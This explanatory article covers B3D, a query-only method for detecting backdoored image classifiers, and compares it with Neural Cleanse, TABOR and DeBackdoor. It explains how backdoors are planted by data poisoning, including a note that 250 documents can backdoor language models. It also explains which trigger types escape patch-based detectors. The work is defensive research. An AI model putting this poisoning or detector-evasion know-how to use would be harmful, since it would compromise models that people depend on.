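# Yinpeng Dong's B3D method for detecting backdoored neural networks by queries alone

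## What is a backdoored model, and why look for one without seeing inside it?

B3D (black-box backdoor detection) is a method for checking whether an image classifier contains a backdoor. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. A backdoored model classifies ordinary images about as well as any other model, but when the trigger is present it returns a label the attacker chose in advance, the target class. An inspector using B3D sends images to the model and reads the probabilities it returns, without seeing the model's weights or training data.

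*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced B3D. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2021 and was published that October at ICCV, a large computer-vision conference. Its seven authors came from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI. The first author, Yinpeng Dong, was a doctoral student at the time; Tsinghua's staff profile, *Yinpeng DONG*, lists 2022 as the year of his PhD.

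### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples, most often with wrong labels, to the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as the first of this kind.

Dong and colleagues illustrate a backdoored model with a road-sign classifier. The attacker picks "Stop" as the target class and a small patch as the trigger, pastes the patch onto a portion of the training images, changes the labels of those images to "Stop" and trains the model as usual. The model learns to recognise road signs from the unaltered images, which are the majority, and to associate the patch with "Stop" from the altered ones. It then labels a 50 speed-limit sign correctly, but labels the same sign as "Stop" when the patch is on it. The reverse mistake is more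 frightening, and Gu and colleagues tested it outdoors. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A short formula describes how the trigger goes onto an image:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the clean image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and x′ is the image with the trigger. The mask m is a list of the same length, with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern p holds the patch's colours. The multiplication is done entry by entry, so x′ takes its values from p where m is 1 and keeps the original values from x everywhere else.

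Such a patch can be tiny. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so a 3×3 patch covers less than 1% of the picture. Dong and colleagues used patches of this size and smaller, in random places and colours, and poisoned 10% of the training images.

*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues that B3D builds on directly, describes two differences between backdoors and adversarial examples, the better-known way to fool a classifier. An attacker has to tamper with the model to insert a backdoor, which an adversarial example doesn't require. Once the backdoor is in place, its trigger works on almost any image, whereas an adversarial example is a change worked out for one image.

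### Why ordinary testing misses it

People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images it was not trained on. Dong and colleagues trained 50 normal CIFAR-10 models and 50 backdoored ones with a 3×3 trigger. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.30% for the normal models and 88.57% for the backdoored ones, a difference of about 73 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. The attack success rate, the share of images carrying the trigger that the backdoored model assigns to the target class, was 100%.

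A buyer could notice a gap of 0.73 points only by comparing the model with a clean version of it, which buyers do not get. On German road signs, the gap was only 0.05 points. Some of the backdoored digit classifiers that Gu and colleagues trained even made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the baseline without a backdoor.

None of the test images contains the trigger, so more testing of the same sort would not help. An inspector cannot try every patch either. A 3×3 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, and with 256 levels for each of three colours in nine pixels, there are roughly 10⁶⁸ combinations of place and pattern. A backdoored model often responds to patches that only resemble the trigger, which makes the search easier, but the inspector still needs some way to guide it.

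### Different defences need different access

Work on backdoor defence covers three easily confused tasks. One is to find and remove poisoned examples from the training data. Another is to screen individual inputs while the model is in use and reject those that seem to carry a trigger. B3D does the third, which is to test whether the model itself contains a backdoor.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later rival detector, explains why someone might first want to know whether a model is backdoored. A developer who puts a purchased model in a self-driving car cannot wait for the car to encounter a road sign carrying the trigger, and the seller probably won't hand over the training data for cleaning.

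An inspector's options also depend on access. With white-box access, the inspector can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs. B3D needs those outputs to include a probability for every class, so in its original form it does not cover hard-label access, where some services return only the winning label. Grey-box access lies in between, though usage varies. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it means having a deployed system's logs and prompts without the weights, while in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) it can mean having part of the weights, some validation data or a stand-in model.

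Dong and colleagues sorted the defences of 2021 by what each required. Their list includes trigger inversion, which reconstructs a likely trigger for each class, and B3D-SS, the version of B3D that uses synthetic images instead of real clean ones.

| Defence | White-box model | Poisoned training data | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | needed | needed | not needed |
| Repairing the model, for instance by pruning and fine-tuning | needed | not needed | needed |
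| Trigger inversion with gradients, as in Neural Cleanse | needed | not needed | needed |
| Detectors and input filters that do without clean images | needed | not needed | not needed |
| B3D | not needed | not needed | needed |
| B3D-SS | not needed | not needed | not needed |

Every earlier family in the table needs white-box access to the model, including one detector that its inventors described as black-box because it used no clean data. The table slightly favors B3D because it omits STRIP, an input filter that Dong and colleagues use for comparison later in the paper and that, according to Popovic and colleagues, needs only queries. But STRIP screens inputs one at a time once the model is running, so it could not have told a buyer in advance whether the model was backdoored.

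### The case for inspecting from outside

Dong and colleagues justify the black-box setting by how organisations buy machine learning. Governments, hospitals and banks buy models for face recognition, medical image analysis or risk assessment, and usually access them as online services. The vendor keeps the design secret as intellectual property and only lets customers query the model. Even a customer who had the weights would probably lack the skill to examine them and would need an outside inspector. Dong and colleagues argue that, for privacy reasons, the inspector would also have to rely on queries.

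Some evidence supported the first half of this argument. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields, and found that 10 relied on machine learning as a service. Dong and colleagues also cite the survey for the claim that backdoors are among the threats that worry industry most, but it gives that claim little support. Asked which single attack would hurt them most, 10 organisations named poisoning in general and only four named backdoored models.

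The part about outside inspectors is more open to dispute, because an inspector could examine the weights on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors study source code in secure "transparency centers", and Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest something similar for machine learning. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that auditors keep asking for more access and companies keep resisting, citing trade secrets and privacy. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders who examine the most advanced systems often get only query access, at the developer's discretion. So the query-only setting that Dong and colleagues assumed in 2021 remains common.

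The query-only assumption fits less well when people download a model. Someone who takes a language model from a public repository has its weights, although *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that they can only query it. Such users lack the training data, an untampered original to compare with, and often the expertise. Black-box inspection is a convenience for them, since they could also use a gradient-based method.

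Dong and colleagues name three parties who might plant the backdoor. The most obvious is the vendor, which controls the whole training process and is the attacker in their formal threat model. Another is a participant in federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. A malicious participant can insert a backdoor through its updates, although NIST notes that most such backdoors fade if the participant stops taking part regularly. The third is an outsider who posts poisoned data online, where someone may later train on it.

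It is uncertain how likely backdoor attacks are in practice. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents it lists, such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, did not involve a secret trigger. But poisoning by an outsider may be easier than it looked in 2021. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. These results may not carry over to image classifiers.

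### Neural Cleanse and the small-trigger premise

B3D takes its basic idea from Neural Cleanse. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier to label any road sign "Stop" when a nine-pixel patch is added. The smallest change that makes the classifier label every image "Stop" is then at most nine pixels. Nobody has trained it to respond to a patch like this for "Pedestrian", so getting every image labeled "Pedestrian" should take a much larger change. An inspector can therefore find the smallest effective patch for each class and look for one that is suspiciously small.

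Wang and colleagues write the premise as a chain of inequalities. If δ(t) is the smallest change that sends all inputs to the target class t, and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger, then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

The left-hand part follows almost from logic alone, provided the trigger works on all inputs. The right-hand part assumes that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice and infect only a minority of the classes. It could fail if the trigger is large or spread out.

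To find the smallest patch for a class c, Wang and colleagues search for the mask m and pattern p that minimise a sum of two terms. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, with X a set of clean images and f(x′) the model's output for an image with the candidate patch, the problem is

minimise over m and p: Σ [ ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ·|m| ], summing over the images x in X.

The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy towards class c, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to c. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%, so a low value means that the patch works. The second term is the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its entries. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of entries that the patch overwrites. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search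 so that the patch keeps moving more than 99% of the clean images into class c while it shrinks.

After repeating this for every class, the inspector has one mask size per class and needs a rule for "suspiciously small". Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the numbers from their own median. Dong and colleagues print the sizes that Neural Cleanse recovered for the ten classes of one CIFAR-10 model:

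37.78, 20.48, 30.10, 36.31, 34.90, 34.67, 37.78, 44.82, 38.19, 31.11

The median is about 35.6 and the MAD is about 2.4, or about 3.5 after multiplying by the standard correction factor of 1.4826. The value 20.48 is 15.1 below the median, or 4.3 corrected deviations. Neural Cleanse treats anything more than 2 corrected deviations below the median as a backdoor, so it flagged the model. (The 44.82 is also an outlier, but an unusually large mask isn't suspicious.) The model was in fact clean, so a small mask is evidence of a backdoor but can mislead, particularly with only ten classes to compare.

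In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the rule separated all six infected models, which scored above 3, from their clean counterparts, which scored below 2. On a road-sign classifier whose trigger was a white 4×4 square, of size 16, the search recovered a patch of size 14.71 in the same place. For one face-recognition model, however, the planted trigger had size 576 and the recovered one 171. The search finds a compact patch that sets off the backdoor, which may differ from the patch the attacker used. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) still includes Neural Cleanse among its baselines.

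The search depends on gradients, however. A mask entry that must be either 0 or 1 has no slope to follow, so Wang and colleagues let each entry take any value from 0 to 1 and improve the mask and pattern step by step with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. Each step uses the slope for every entry, which measures how a slight change to that entry would affect the objective. Someone who holds the weights can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. A customer with query access can calculate the objective, since it depends only on the returned probabilities and the customer's chosen mask, but the service supplies no slopes. Dong and colleagues kept the objective and estimated the slopes from queries.

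## How does B3D find a trigger using only the model's answers?

B3D can measure how well a patch works, but not the gradient, so it tries many patches and learns from both successes and failures. A patch that fails still gives some information about which pixels to leave alone. Trying random patches and keeping only the best one would discard that information and waste most of the queries. B3D takes its approach from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods described in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011). NES keeps a probability distribution over candidates instead of a single candidate. It draws a batch, measures each one, and shifts the distribution towards the draws that did well.

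### From one patch to a distribution over patches

For each class c, B3D keeps two lists of numbers, θm for the mask and θp for the pattern. Both pass through the function

g(θ) = ½(tanh θ + 1),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, for example, and 1 into 0.88. Each mask entry is then a coin flip that comes out as 1 with probability g(θm). For the pattern, B3D draws a number from a normal distribution with centre θp and standard deviation σ, and squashes it with g to get a valid colour:

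m ~ Bernoulli(g(θm)), p = g(θp + σε), with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Write F(m, p) for the objective that B3D shares with Neural Cleanse, the cross-entropy towards class c plus λ times the mask size. B3D minimises its average over the draws:

J(θm, θp) = E[F(m, p)].

Each mask entry is either 0 or 1, but the probability that it is 1 can vary continuously. The average loss J changes smoothly with that probability, so it has a gradient even though every sampled mask is binary. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) notes that evolution strategies are mostly used for problems with continuous variables, and Dong and colleagues present their combination of randomly sampled binary masks and continuous colours as the new part of the algorithm. Neural Cleanse had avoided the problem of binary masks by allowing fractional values.

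### Estimating the slopes from queries

Take the mask first and ignore the pattern for a moment. The average loss is the sum, over all possible masks, of π(m)·F(m), where π(m) is the probability of drawing m. Only π depends on θm, so the slope of the average is the sum of F(m)·∇π(m). Nobody can query every mask. But ∇π equals π·∇log π, which turns the sum back into an average:

∇J = E[F(m)·∇log π(m)].

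Random draws can estimate an average. For a coin flip, log π is log g when the entry is in the mask and log(1 − g) when it is out. The slope of g is 2g(1 − g), so the two cases give 2(1 − g) and −2g, which are both equal to 2(m − g). With k sampled masks, the estimate is

∇J ≈ (1/k) Σ F(mⱼ)·2(mⱼ − g(θm)).

A pixel with θ = 0 is in the mask half the time. If the loss is 1 when the pixel is in the mask and 3 when it is out, one draw of each kind contributes 1 × 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 and 3 × 2(0 − 0.5) = −3. Their average is −1, which is also the exact slope. A descent step moves against the slope, so θ goes up and the pixel becomes more likely to be in the mask. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step of the Adam optimiser raises θ to 0.05 and the probability to 52.5%.

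The two draws gave the right answer here only because they differed. A quarter of the time, both would put the pixel in the mask, and the estimate would be +1, which pushes the pixel the wrong way. With 50 draws, the typical error falls to about 0.28. Estimates for a real mask are harder because more than a thousand entries flip at once and each measured loss reflects all of them. But the same 50 losses are used to compute the estimate for every entry, so the number of queries per step doesn't grow with the size of the image.

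The pattern works in much the same way. For a normal distribution with a fixed width, ∇log π comes to ε/σ, so the estimate is

∇J ≈ (1/kσ) Σ F(pⱼ)·εⱼ, where pⱼ = g(θp + σεⱼ).

If brighter draws of a pixel tend to have a lower loss, the pixel's θp moves up and the patch gets brighter there.

Strictly, the mask formula uses a loss averaged over all patterns, and the pattern formula uses one averaged over all masks. Dong and colleagues approximate both. They fix the pattern at its centre, g(θp), while sampling masks, and use the average mask, g(θm), while sampling patterns. Fixing the pattern should matter little, because at σ = 0.1 one standard deviation moves a mid-grey pixel by only 5% of the colour range. Using the average mask is a rougher approximation. Early in the search, many of its values are fractions, so the model receives images with a half-transparent patch that no sampled mask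 could produce. The loss on such an image is not the average of the losses on the binary versions, though the difference disappears as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. The size term is unaffected, because the average mask has the same size as the sampled masks do on average.

Put together, one step of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of clean images.
2. Draw 50 masks, measure the loss of each with the central pattern, and estimate the slopes for θm.
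3. Draw 50 patterns, measure the loss of each with the average mask, and estimate the slopes for θp.
4. Update both lists with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.05.

B3D repeats this until the search converges, then starts again for the next class. As in Neural Cleanse, λ rises or falls with the patch's recent success rate. Dong and colleagues report similar results for any number of draws from 20 to 100.

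### Why B3D leaves out the natural gradient

NES is named after the natural gradient, a correction that B3D omits. Wierstra and colleagues found that plain slopes make the search unstable when it also has to learn the width σ of its normal distribution. The width must shrink for the search to settle on an optimum, but the updates grow in proportion to 1/σ, so the search overshoots and has to start over. They therefore used the natural gradient, which multiplies the slopes by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much the distribution changes when its parameters change.

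B3D keeps σ fixed, so this problem does not arise for the pattern, and the correction would only rescale every step by the same constant. For the mask, the correction would be harmful. The Fisher matrix entry for each pixel is 4g(1 − g), which is 1 when the probability g is 50%, about 0.04 at 99% and about 0.004 at 99.9%. Its inverse would therefore multiply the estimated slope by about 25 at 99% and 250 at 99.9%, so one unlucky draw could drastically change a nearly finished mask. Dong and colleagues argue this from the formula and report no experiment with natural gradients.

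### The cost in queries

Each step takes 100 loss evaluations, and each of those covers a whole minibatch. The paper gives neither the batch size nor the number of steps, so its query total is unknown. For illustration, assume 32 images per batch, 1,000 steps and ten classes. Counting every model evaluation as one query, as Hwang and Seok (2026) do in *What Response Marginals Miss*, the inspection takes

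32 × 100 × 1,000 × 10 = 32 million queries.

On the same assumptions, Neural Cleanse would need 320,000 evaluations, each with a backward pass. B3D needs roughly 100 times as many because it can't see the weights.

Whether 32 million queries is too many depends on who is inspecting the model. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper on attacks that reconstruct faces from a recognition service, puts the price of 100,000 queries at about $100. At that rate, the queries in this illustration would cost $32,000, and those for a model with 43 classes, such as one for German road signs, would cost about $138,000. The same paper points out that a provider can easily notice so many similar requests and cut them off. An inspector invited by the vendor would not be cut off, and might not pay per query.

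B3D could also save time by stopping the search early for most classes. Wang and colleagues did this with a face-recognition model that had 1,283 classes, for which the full search took 5.2 hours. The infected class rose to the top of the ranking within about a dozen iterations, so they ran the full search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, which cut the time by 75%. B3D's ranking may take longer to settle because its slopes are noisy.

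### When is a mask suspiciously small?

After the search, B3D can round each mask probability to 0 or 1. To compare B3D with Neural Cleanse, Dong and colleagues instead summed the unrounded probabilities, so the size of a B3D mask is the expected number of entries equal to 1.

Dong and colleagues then looked for outliers among the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation (MAD), as Neural Cleanse does. According to NIST's *Median Absolute Deviation*, the corrected MAD roughly equals the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Dong and colleagues found that the MAD performed poorly in some cases, especially with few classes, where the mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution. They added a rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median, and applied it to Neural Cleanse too.

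The clean CIFAR-10 model that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged shows how the verdict depends on the method. The paper prints the mask sizes from all three methods. Taking the rows in the order of their labels, the figures for class 1, the class that Neural Cleanse picked out, are:

| Method | Median size | Corrected MAD | Size for class 1 | Corrected MADs below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 35.6 | 3.5 | 20.48 | 4.3 |
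| B3D | 42.2 | 4.9 | 31.59 | 2.15 |
| B3D-SS | 39.0 | 14.0 | 27.77 | 0.8 |

With Neural Cleanse's cut-off of 2, B3D would have flagged this clean model as well. Dong and colleagues do not state the cut-off they used, and they present the model as an error of Neural Cleanse without saying whether B3D flagged it. Either they used a higher cut-off or B3D made the same mistake by a smaller margin. A cut-off of 2 is low when there are several classes to test. If ten mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about one clean model in five would have at least one mask that far below the median by chance.

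The quarter rule doesn't affect the result in this example. A quarter of Neural Cleanse's median is 8.9, and the mask for class 1 is more than twice that size. Neural Cleanse flagged the class anyway, so a mask evidently needs to fail only one of the two tests. The quarter rule can therefore catch backdoors that the MAD test misses, but it cannot prevent a false alarm. It might be needed for cases like the B3D-SS row, where the sizes vary so much that even an empty mask would be only 2.8 corrected deviations below the median. With a cut-off of 3, the MAD test could never flag a mask in that row.

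Dong and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's error to its fractional masks. The mask it found for class 1 was faint and covered a large region. Two hundred entries of 0.1 add up to 20, the same as 20 entries of 1, so a large, faint mask can have the same total as a small, opaque one, even though they look very different. B3D is less likely to find a faint mask because each mask entry it samples either replaces that part of the image or leaves it unchanged.

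### B3D-SS: making the images by query

B3D needs clean images to put its patches on. The experiments used the full test sets, with 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 12,630 for the road signs. B3D-SS uses synthetic images instead. These do not have to look like anything recognizable, but the real trigger must work on them, and there should not be many other small patches that work as well.

The images must also be spread evenly over the classes. If the model already labels most of a batch of random images "Pedestrian", very small changes will get the whole batch labelled "Pedestrian", so the search returns a tiny mask for that class whether or not there is a backdoor.

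For each class, B3D-SS starts with a set of random images and adjusts them until the model puts them in that class. It adjusts them the same way it adjusts the pattern, by adding random noise to an image, measuring the loss, and moving the image away from noise that raised the loss. Dong and colleagues made 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and the road signs. With 50 noise samples per image, each update of all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images adds 50,000 queries.

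Random noise was a good enough starting point for images of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain 3,072 numbers each. It failed on ImageNet, where the photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers each. For ImageNet, Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images from BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic images. They do not say what data their BigGAN was trained on. If it was ImageNet, as is common, then B3D-SS worked without clean images only in a narrow sense, because the generator had already learned from photographs very similar to the classifier's training data. Someone inspecting a medical classifier may not have such a generator.

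### Rejecting inputs that carry the trigger

A customer who finds a backdoor through queries alone cannot retrain the model. Dong and colleagues suggest continuing to use it and refusing any input that seems to carry the trigger. The test is to paste the recovered trigger onto the input and see whether the model's answer changes:

S(x) = D_KL( f(x) ‖ f(x with the recovered trigger) ).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For example, a two-class model with "Stop" as the target class might give a clean speed-limit sign a 5% probability of being "Stop", and 99% once the recovered trigger is added, so S is about 4.2. If the sign already had the attacker's patch on it, adding the recovered trigger might only raise the probability from 98% to 99%, so S would be about 0.004. Inputs with a low S are therefore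 rejected.

Each result below is an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen clean image gets a higher S than a randomly chosen image with the trigger, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. STRIP, the input filter mentioned earlier, and kernel density, another filter, use their own scores instead of S.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| S with B3D's trigger | 0.9958 | 0.9946 | 0.9806 |
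| S with B3D-SS's trigger | 0.9856 | 0.9924 | 0.9833 |
| S with Neural Cleanse's trigger | 0.9948 | 0.9962 | 0.9812 |
| Kernel density | 0.9585 | 0.9874 | 0.9328 |
| STRIP | 0.9332 | 0.4937 | 0.7126 |

The three triggers do about equally well, so the good results come more from the score S than from B3D's search. The comparison with STRIP is also somewhat unequal, because S can be used only after someone has found the backdoor and its target class, while STRIP needs neither. S might also confuse clean images of the target class with attacks, which the paper does not discuss. When the target class is "Stop", a genuine stop sign is still labelled "Stop" after the trigger is added, so its S could be low too. The high AUROCs suggest that this was not a serious problem in these tests, but a customer would want to know how many real stop signs the filter rejects at a given threshold.

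### What B3D assumes

- The model returns a probability for every class. A slight change to a patch usually alters the probabilities without altering the winning label, and with labels alone most of the 50 draws could look equally good. *AEVA* (2021) presents a detector for that harder case, which needs only the label and 40 clean images per class.
- The trigger is a small patch that looks the same on every image. The search covers only masks and patterns, so it has no way to describe a trigger that bends the whole picture slightly, for example.
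- The attacker has infected only a few classes. Popovic and colleagues point out that an all-to-all attack, which sends each source class to a different target, can produce small masks for many classes at once. The median is then small too, and no class stands out.
- The inspector can send a very large number of queries, probably millions, and the provider will keep answering them.

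## How well does B3D detect backdoors?

Dong and colleagues tested B3D in 2021 almost entirely on backdoors that met these assumptions. For the main tests, they trained 572 image classifiers using ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network design. A quarter of the classifiers were normal, and the rest were backdoored with a small patch and a single target class.

For CIFAR-10, Dong's team trained 200 models: 50 normal ones and 50 backdoored ones for each of three trigger sizes, 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 pixels. For GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, they trained 172 models: 43 normal ones and, for each trigger size, one backdoored model targeting each class. Training hundreds of models on all of ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so they used ten of its classes, with about 1,300 photographs each. They trained 50 normal models on these and 50 backdoored ones for each of three fixed 15×15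 trigger patterns. They gave B3D only 500 clean images for ImageNet, far fewer than for the other two datasets.

Dong and colleagues compared B3D with two detectors that use gradients, Neural Cleanse and TABOR. Wenbo Guo and colleagues published TABOR in 2019. It refines Neural Cleanse by adding penalty terms to the objective. Guo's team had not released its code, so Dong's team used an unofficial version, and the original might have done better.

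| Detector | Access to the model | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | white-box | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| TABOR | white-box | 95.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| B3D | queries only | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B3D-SS | queries only | 97.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

Three quarters of the models were backdoored, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 75%. All four detectors did far better and differed little in accuracy, although B3D, unlike the gradient-based methods, had no access to the models' weights. On CIFAR-10, B3D made 5 mistakes in 200 and Neural Cleanse made 10, while on the ImageNet subset both made 8.

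### Which class did B3D accuse?

These accuracy figures measure only whether a detector flagged the right models. Dong and colleagues also checked which classes it accused, and sorted the results into four cases:

- Case I: the detector flags a backdoored model and reports only the true target class.
- Case II: it reports the true target class and at least one other.
- Case III: it flags a normal model, or flags a backdoored model but reports only wrong classes.
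- Case IV: it flags nothing, which is correct for a normal model and a miss for a backdoored one.

The table below gives B3D's results. It splits cases III and IV so that successes and failures appear in separate columns. The last row covers 200 more CIFAR-10 models, which used VGG-16, an older network design.

| Models | True class only | True class and others | Wrong classes only | Missed | Normal models flagged |
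|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 130 of 150 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 2 of 50 |
| Road signs | 71 of 129 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 43 |
| ImageNet subset | 141 of 150 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 113 of 150 | 28 | 4 | 5 | 1 of 50 |

B3D had a perfect score on road signs, but in 58 of the 129 backdoored models it flagged at least one wrong class along with the backdoor's target class. With one-pixel triggers, it flagged only the target class in 10 of 43 models. Neural Cleanse, which doesn't rely on queries alone, had the same problem and flagged only the target class in 80 of the 129, so the query-only search is not the main cause.

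Dong and colleagues think that poisoning affects more classes than the attacker intended. In one CIFAR-10 model with target class 0, B3D also found a small working patch for class 9, and they concluded that the model had two backdoors. The normal road-sign models support this view. B3D computed 1,849 masks for them, one for each of the 43 classes in each of 43 models, and flagged none. If the extra classes flagged in backdoored models were chance outliers, some should have appeared in the normal models too.

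Extra flagged classes matter little to a buyer who rejects any suspicious model. They are a bigger problem for a customer who keeps the model and filters its inputs, because the filter described earlier only works if the customer knows the true target class.

Dong and colleagues report 97.0% accuracy for B3D on the VGG-16 models, but this counts as successes four backdoored models in which B3D flagged only wrong classes. If those count as failures, its accuracy is 95.0%. Neural Cleanse drops from 98.5% to 97.0% on the same basis.

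B3D often finds a patch that differs from the planted one, even when it identifies the right class. For the 3×3 triggers on CIFAR-10, which cover nine pixels, its masks had an average size of 3.5 but still moved 98.9% of images into the target class. Dong and colleagues also tested five models with one-pixel triggers by placing the trigger at every position in the image, and it worked in many places besides the original one. This makes the search easier, because it can succeed by finding any of those positions.

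Seven of B3D's eight misses on the ImageNet subset involved the same pattern out of three. The masks B3D recovered for this pattern averaged 86 in size, compared with 23 and 57 for the other two, so they probably stood out less from the masks of uninfected classes. Neural Cleanse missed five of the same 50 models.

### False alarms

Most of Neural Cleanse's mistakes on CIFAR-10 were false alarms. It flagged 8 of the 50 normal models, while B3D flagged 2. Dong and colleagues blame Neural Cleanse's false alarms on the faint, fractional masks described earlier.

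The explanation is plausible, but the counts are small. If the two methods were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 3% to 11% of the time, depending on how many models both flagged, which the paper does not report. B3D's advantage also mostly disappears on other models. On the ImageNet subset, Neural Cleanse flagged two normal models and B3D flagged none. Neither flagged any on road signs, and each flagged one in the VGG-16 tests. Neural Cleanse used fractional masks in all of these tests, so something about the CIFAR-10 ResNet models must have mattered too.

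False alarms matter more to a buyer than these tests suggest, because most models on sale are presumably clean. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and B3D performs as it did on the CIFAR-10 ResNet models, catching 98% of backdoored models and flagging 4% of clean ones. About four out of five alarms would then be false.

### Other attacks in the 2021 paper

Dong and colleagues also tried other kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10. In 50 models, they blended the trigger into the image at 20% strength instead of pasting it on top, and B3D detected all 50. The trigger was still a 3×3 patch, so this test does not cover blended attacks that spread a faint pattern over the whole image.

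Another 50 models had label-consistent backdoors, which the attacker plants without mislabeling any images. The attacker distorts images from the target class so that their normal content is hard to learn, then adds the trigger, which the model learns to rely on instead. B3D detected 47 of these models and B3D-SS detected all 50.

The remaining tests used very few models. B3D detected all three models trained with random flips and crops, a common way to enlarge a training set. It also found both backdoors in a model with two target classes. In a model with two triggers for the same target class, it found only one, which was enough to flag the model. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about B3D and tried to evade it.

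### How DeBackdoor searches

Popovic and colleagues, who presented DeBackdoor at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, tested B3D on a wider range of backdoors. DeBackdoor also works by queries alone, but it searches differently and uses a different rule to decide whether a network is backdoored.

DeBackdoor tries to maximise the attack success rate of a candidate trigger. The plain success rate is hard to use in a search because it changes only when an image gets a new label. Suppose a change to the patch raises the probability of "Stop" from 30% to 45% while "Pedestrian" stays ahead at 50%. The patch has improved, but the success rate is the same as before. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version:

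smoothed success rate = average over the images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)).

Here δ is the model's score for the target class minus its highest score for any other class, and λ sets how sharply the result jumps when the target class becomes the highest-scoring class. This λ is unrelated to the λ in B3D's objective. In the example, δ rises from −0.20 to −0.05, so the smoothed rate goes up.

Popovic and colleagues define δ with probabilities, but they cannot have computed it exactly that way. The difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so with their preferred λ of 0.6 the smoothed rate could never exceed 0.65, yet they report values as high as 0.999. They presumably used the network's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. An inspector can recover the differences between raw scores by subtracting the logarithms of the probabilities, so the method would still work with the same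 access as B3D.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly tries a small random change, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps any change that raises the smoothed rate. It also keeps changes that lower the rate, often at the start but almost never by the end. Accepting worse patches early lets the search move on from a patch that no single small change can improve but that is still far from the best. With 32 images and 10,000 steps, the search needs about 320,000 model evaluations per class if it stores the current patch's score.

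DeBackdoor then flags the model if the best trigger for any class has a smoothed rate above 95%, without comparing classes.

### B3D on newer backdoors

Popovic and colleagues ran B3D and DeBackdoor on 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition. The triggers were patches of varying shape and size, or faint patterns blended over the whole image. DeBackdoor outperformed B3D and all 39 competition entries.

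Some of the patches were large enough to undermine B3D's premise. They measured up to 10×10 pixels on 28×28 images of handwritten digits. A patch that big can turn one digit into another, so even a clean model may have an effective patch for several classes. In DeBackdoor's own results for these models, every wrong guess about the target class was the digit 8, which is easy to make from other digits.

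The next tests used attacks whose triggers vary from image to image. WaNet warps the whole image slightly, so the pixel changes depend on what the image shows. LIRA trains a second network to produce faint noise for each image. On WaNet, B3D did better than chance only with handwritten digits, the simplest of the three datasets. B3D did better on LIRA, which Popovic and colleagues attribute to a side effect of the attack, in which the model also learns to respond to some fixed patterns that B3D can detect.

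B3D detected MMS-BD, an attack on several models at once in which the position of a small patch determines which model misclassifies the input. Each model still has a small patch and one target class, as B3D assumes.

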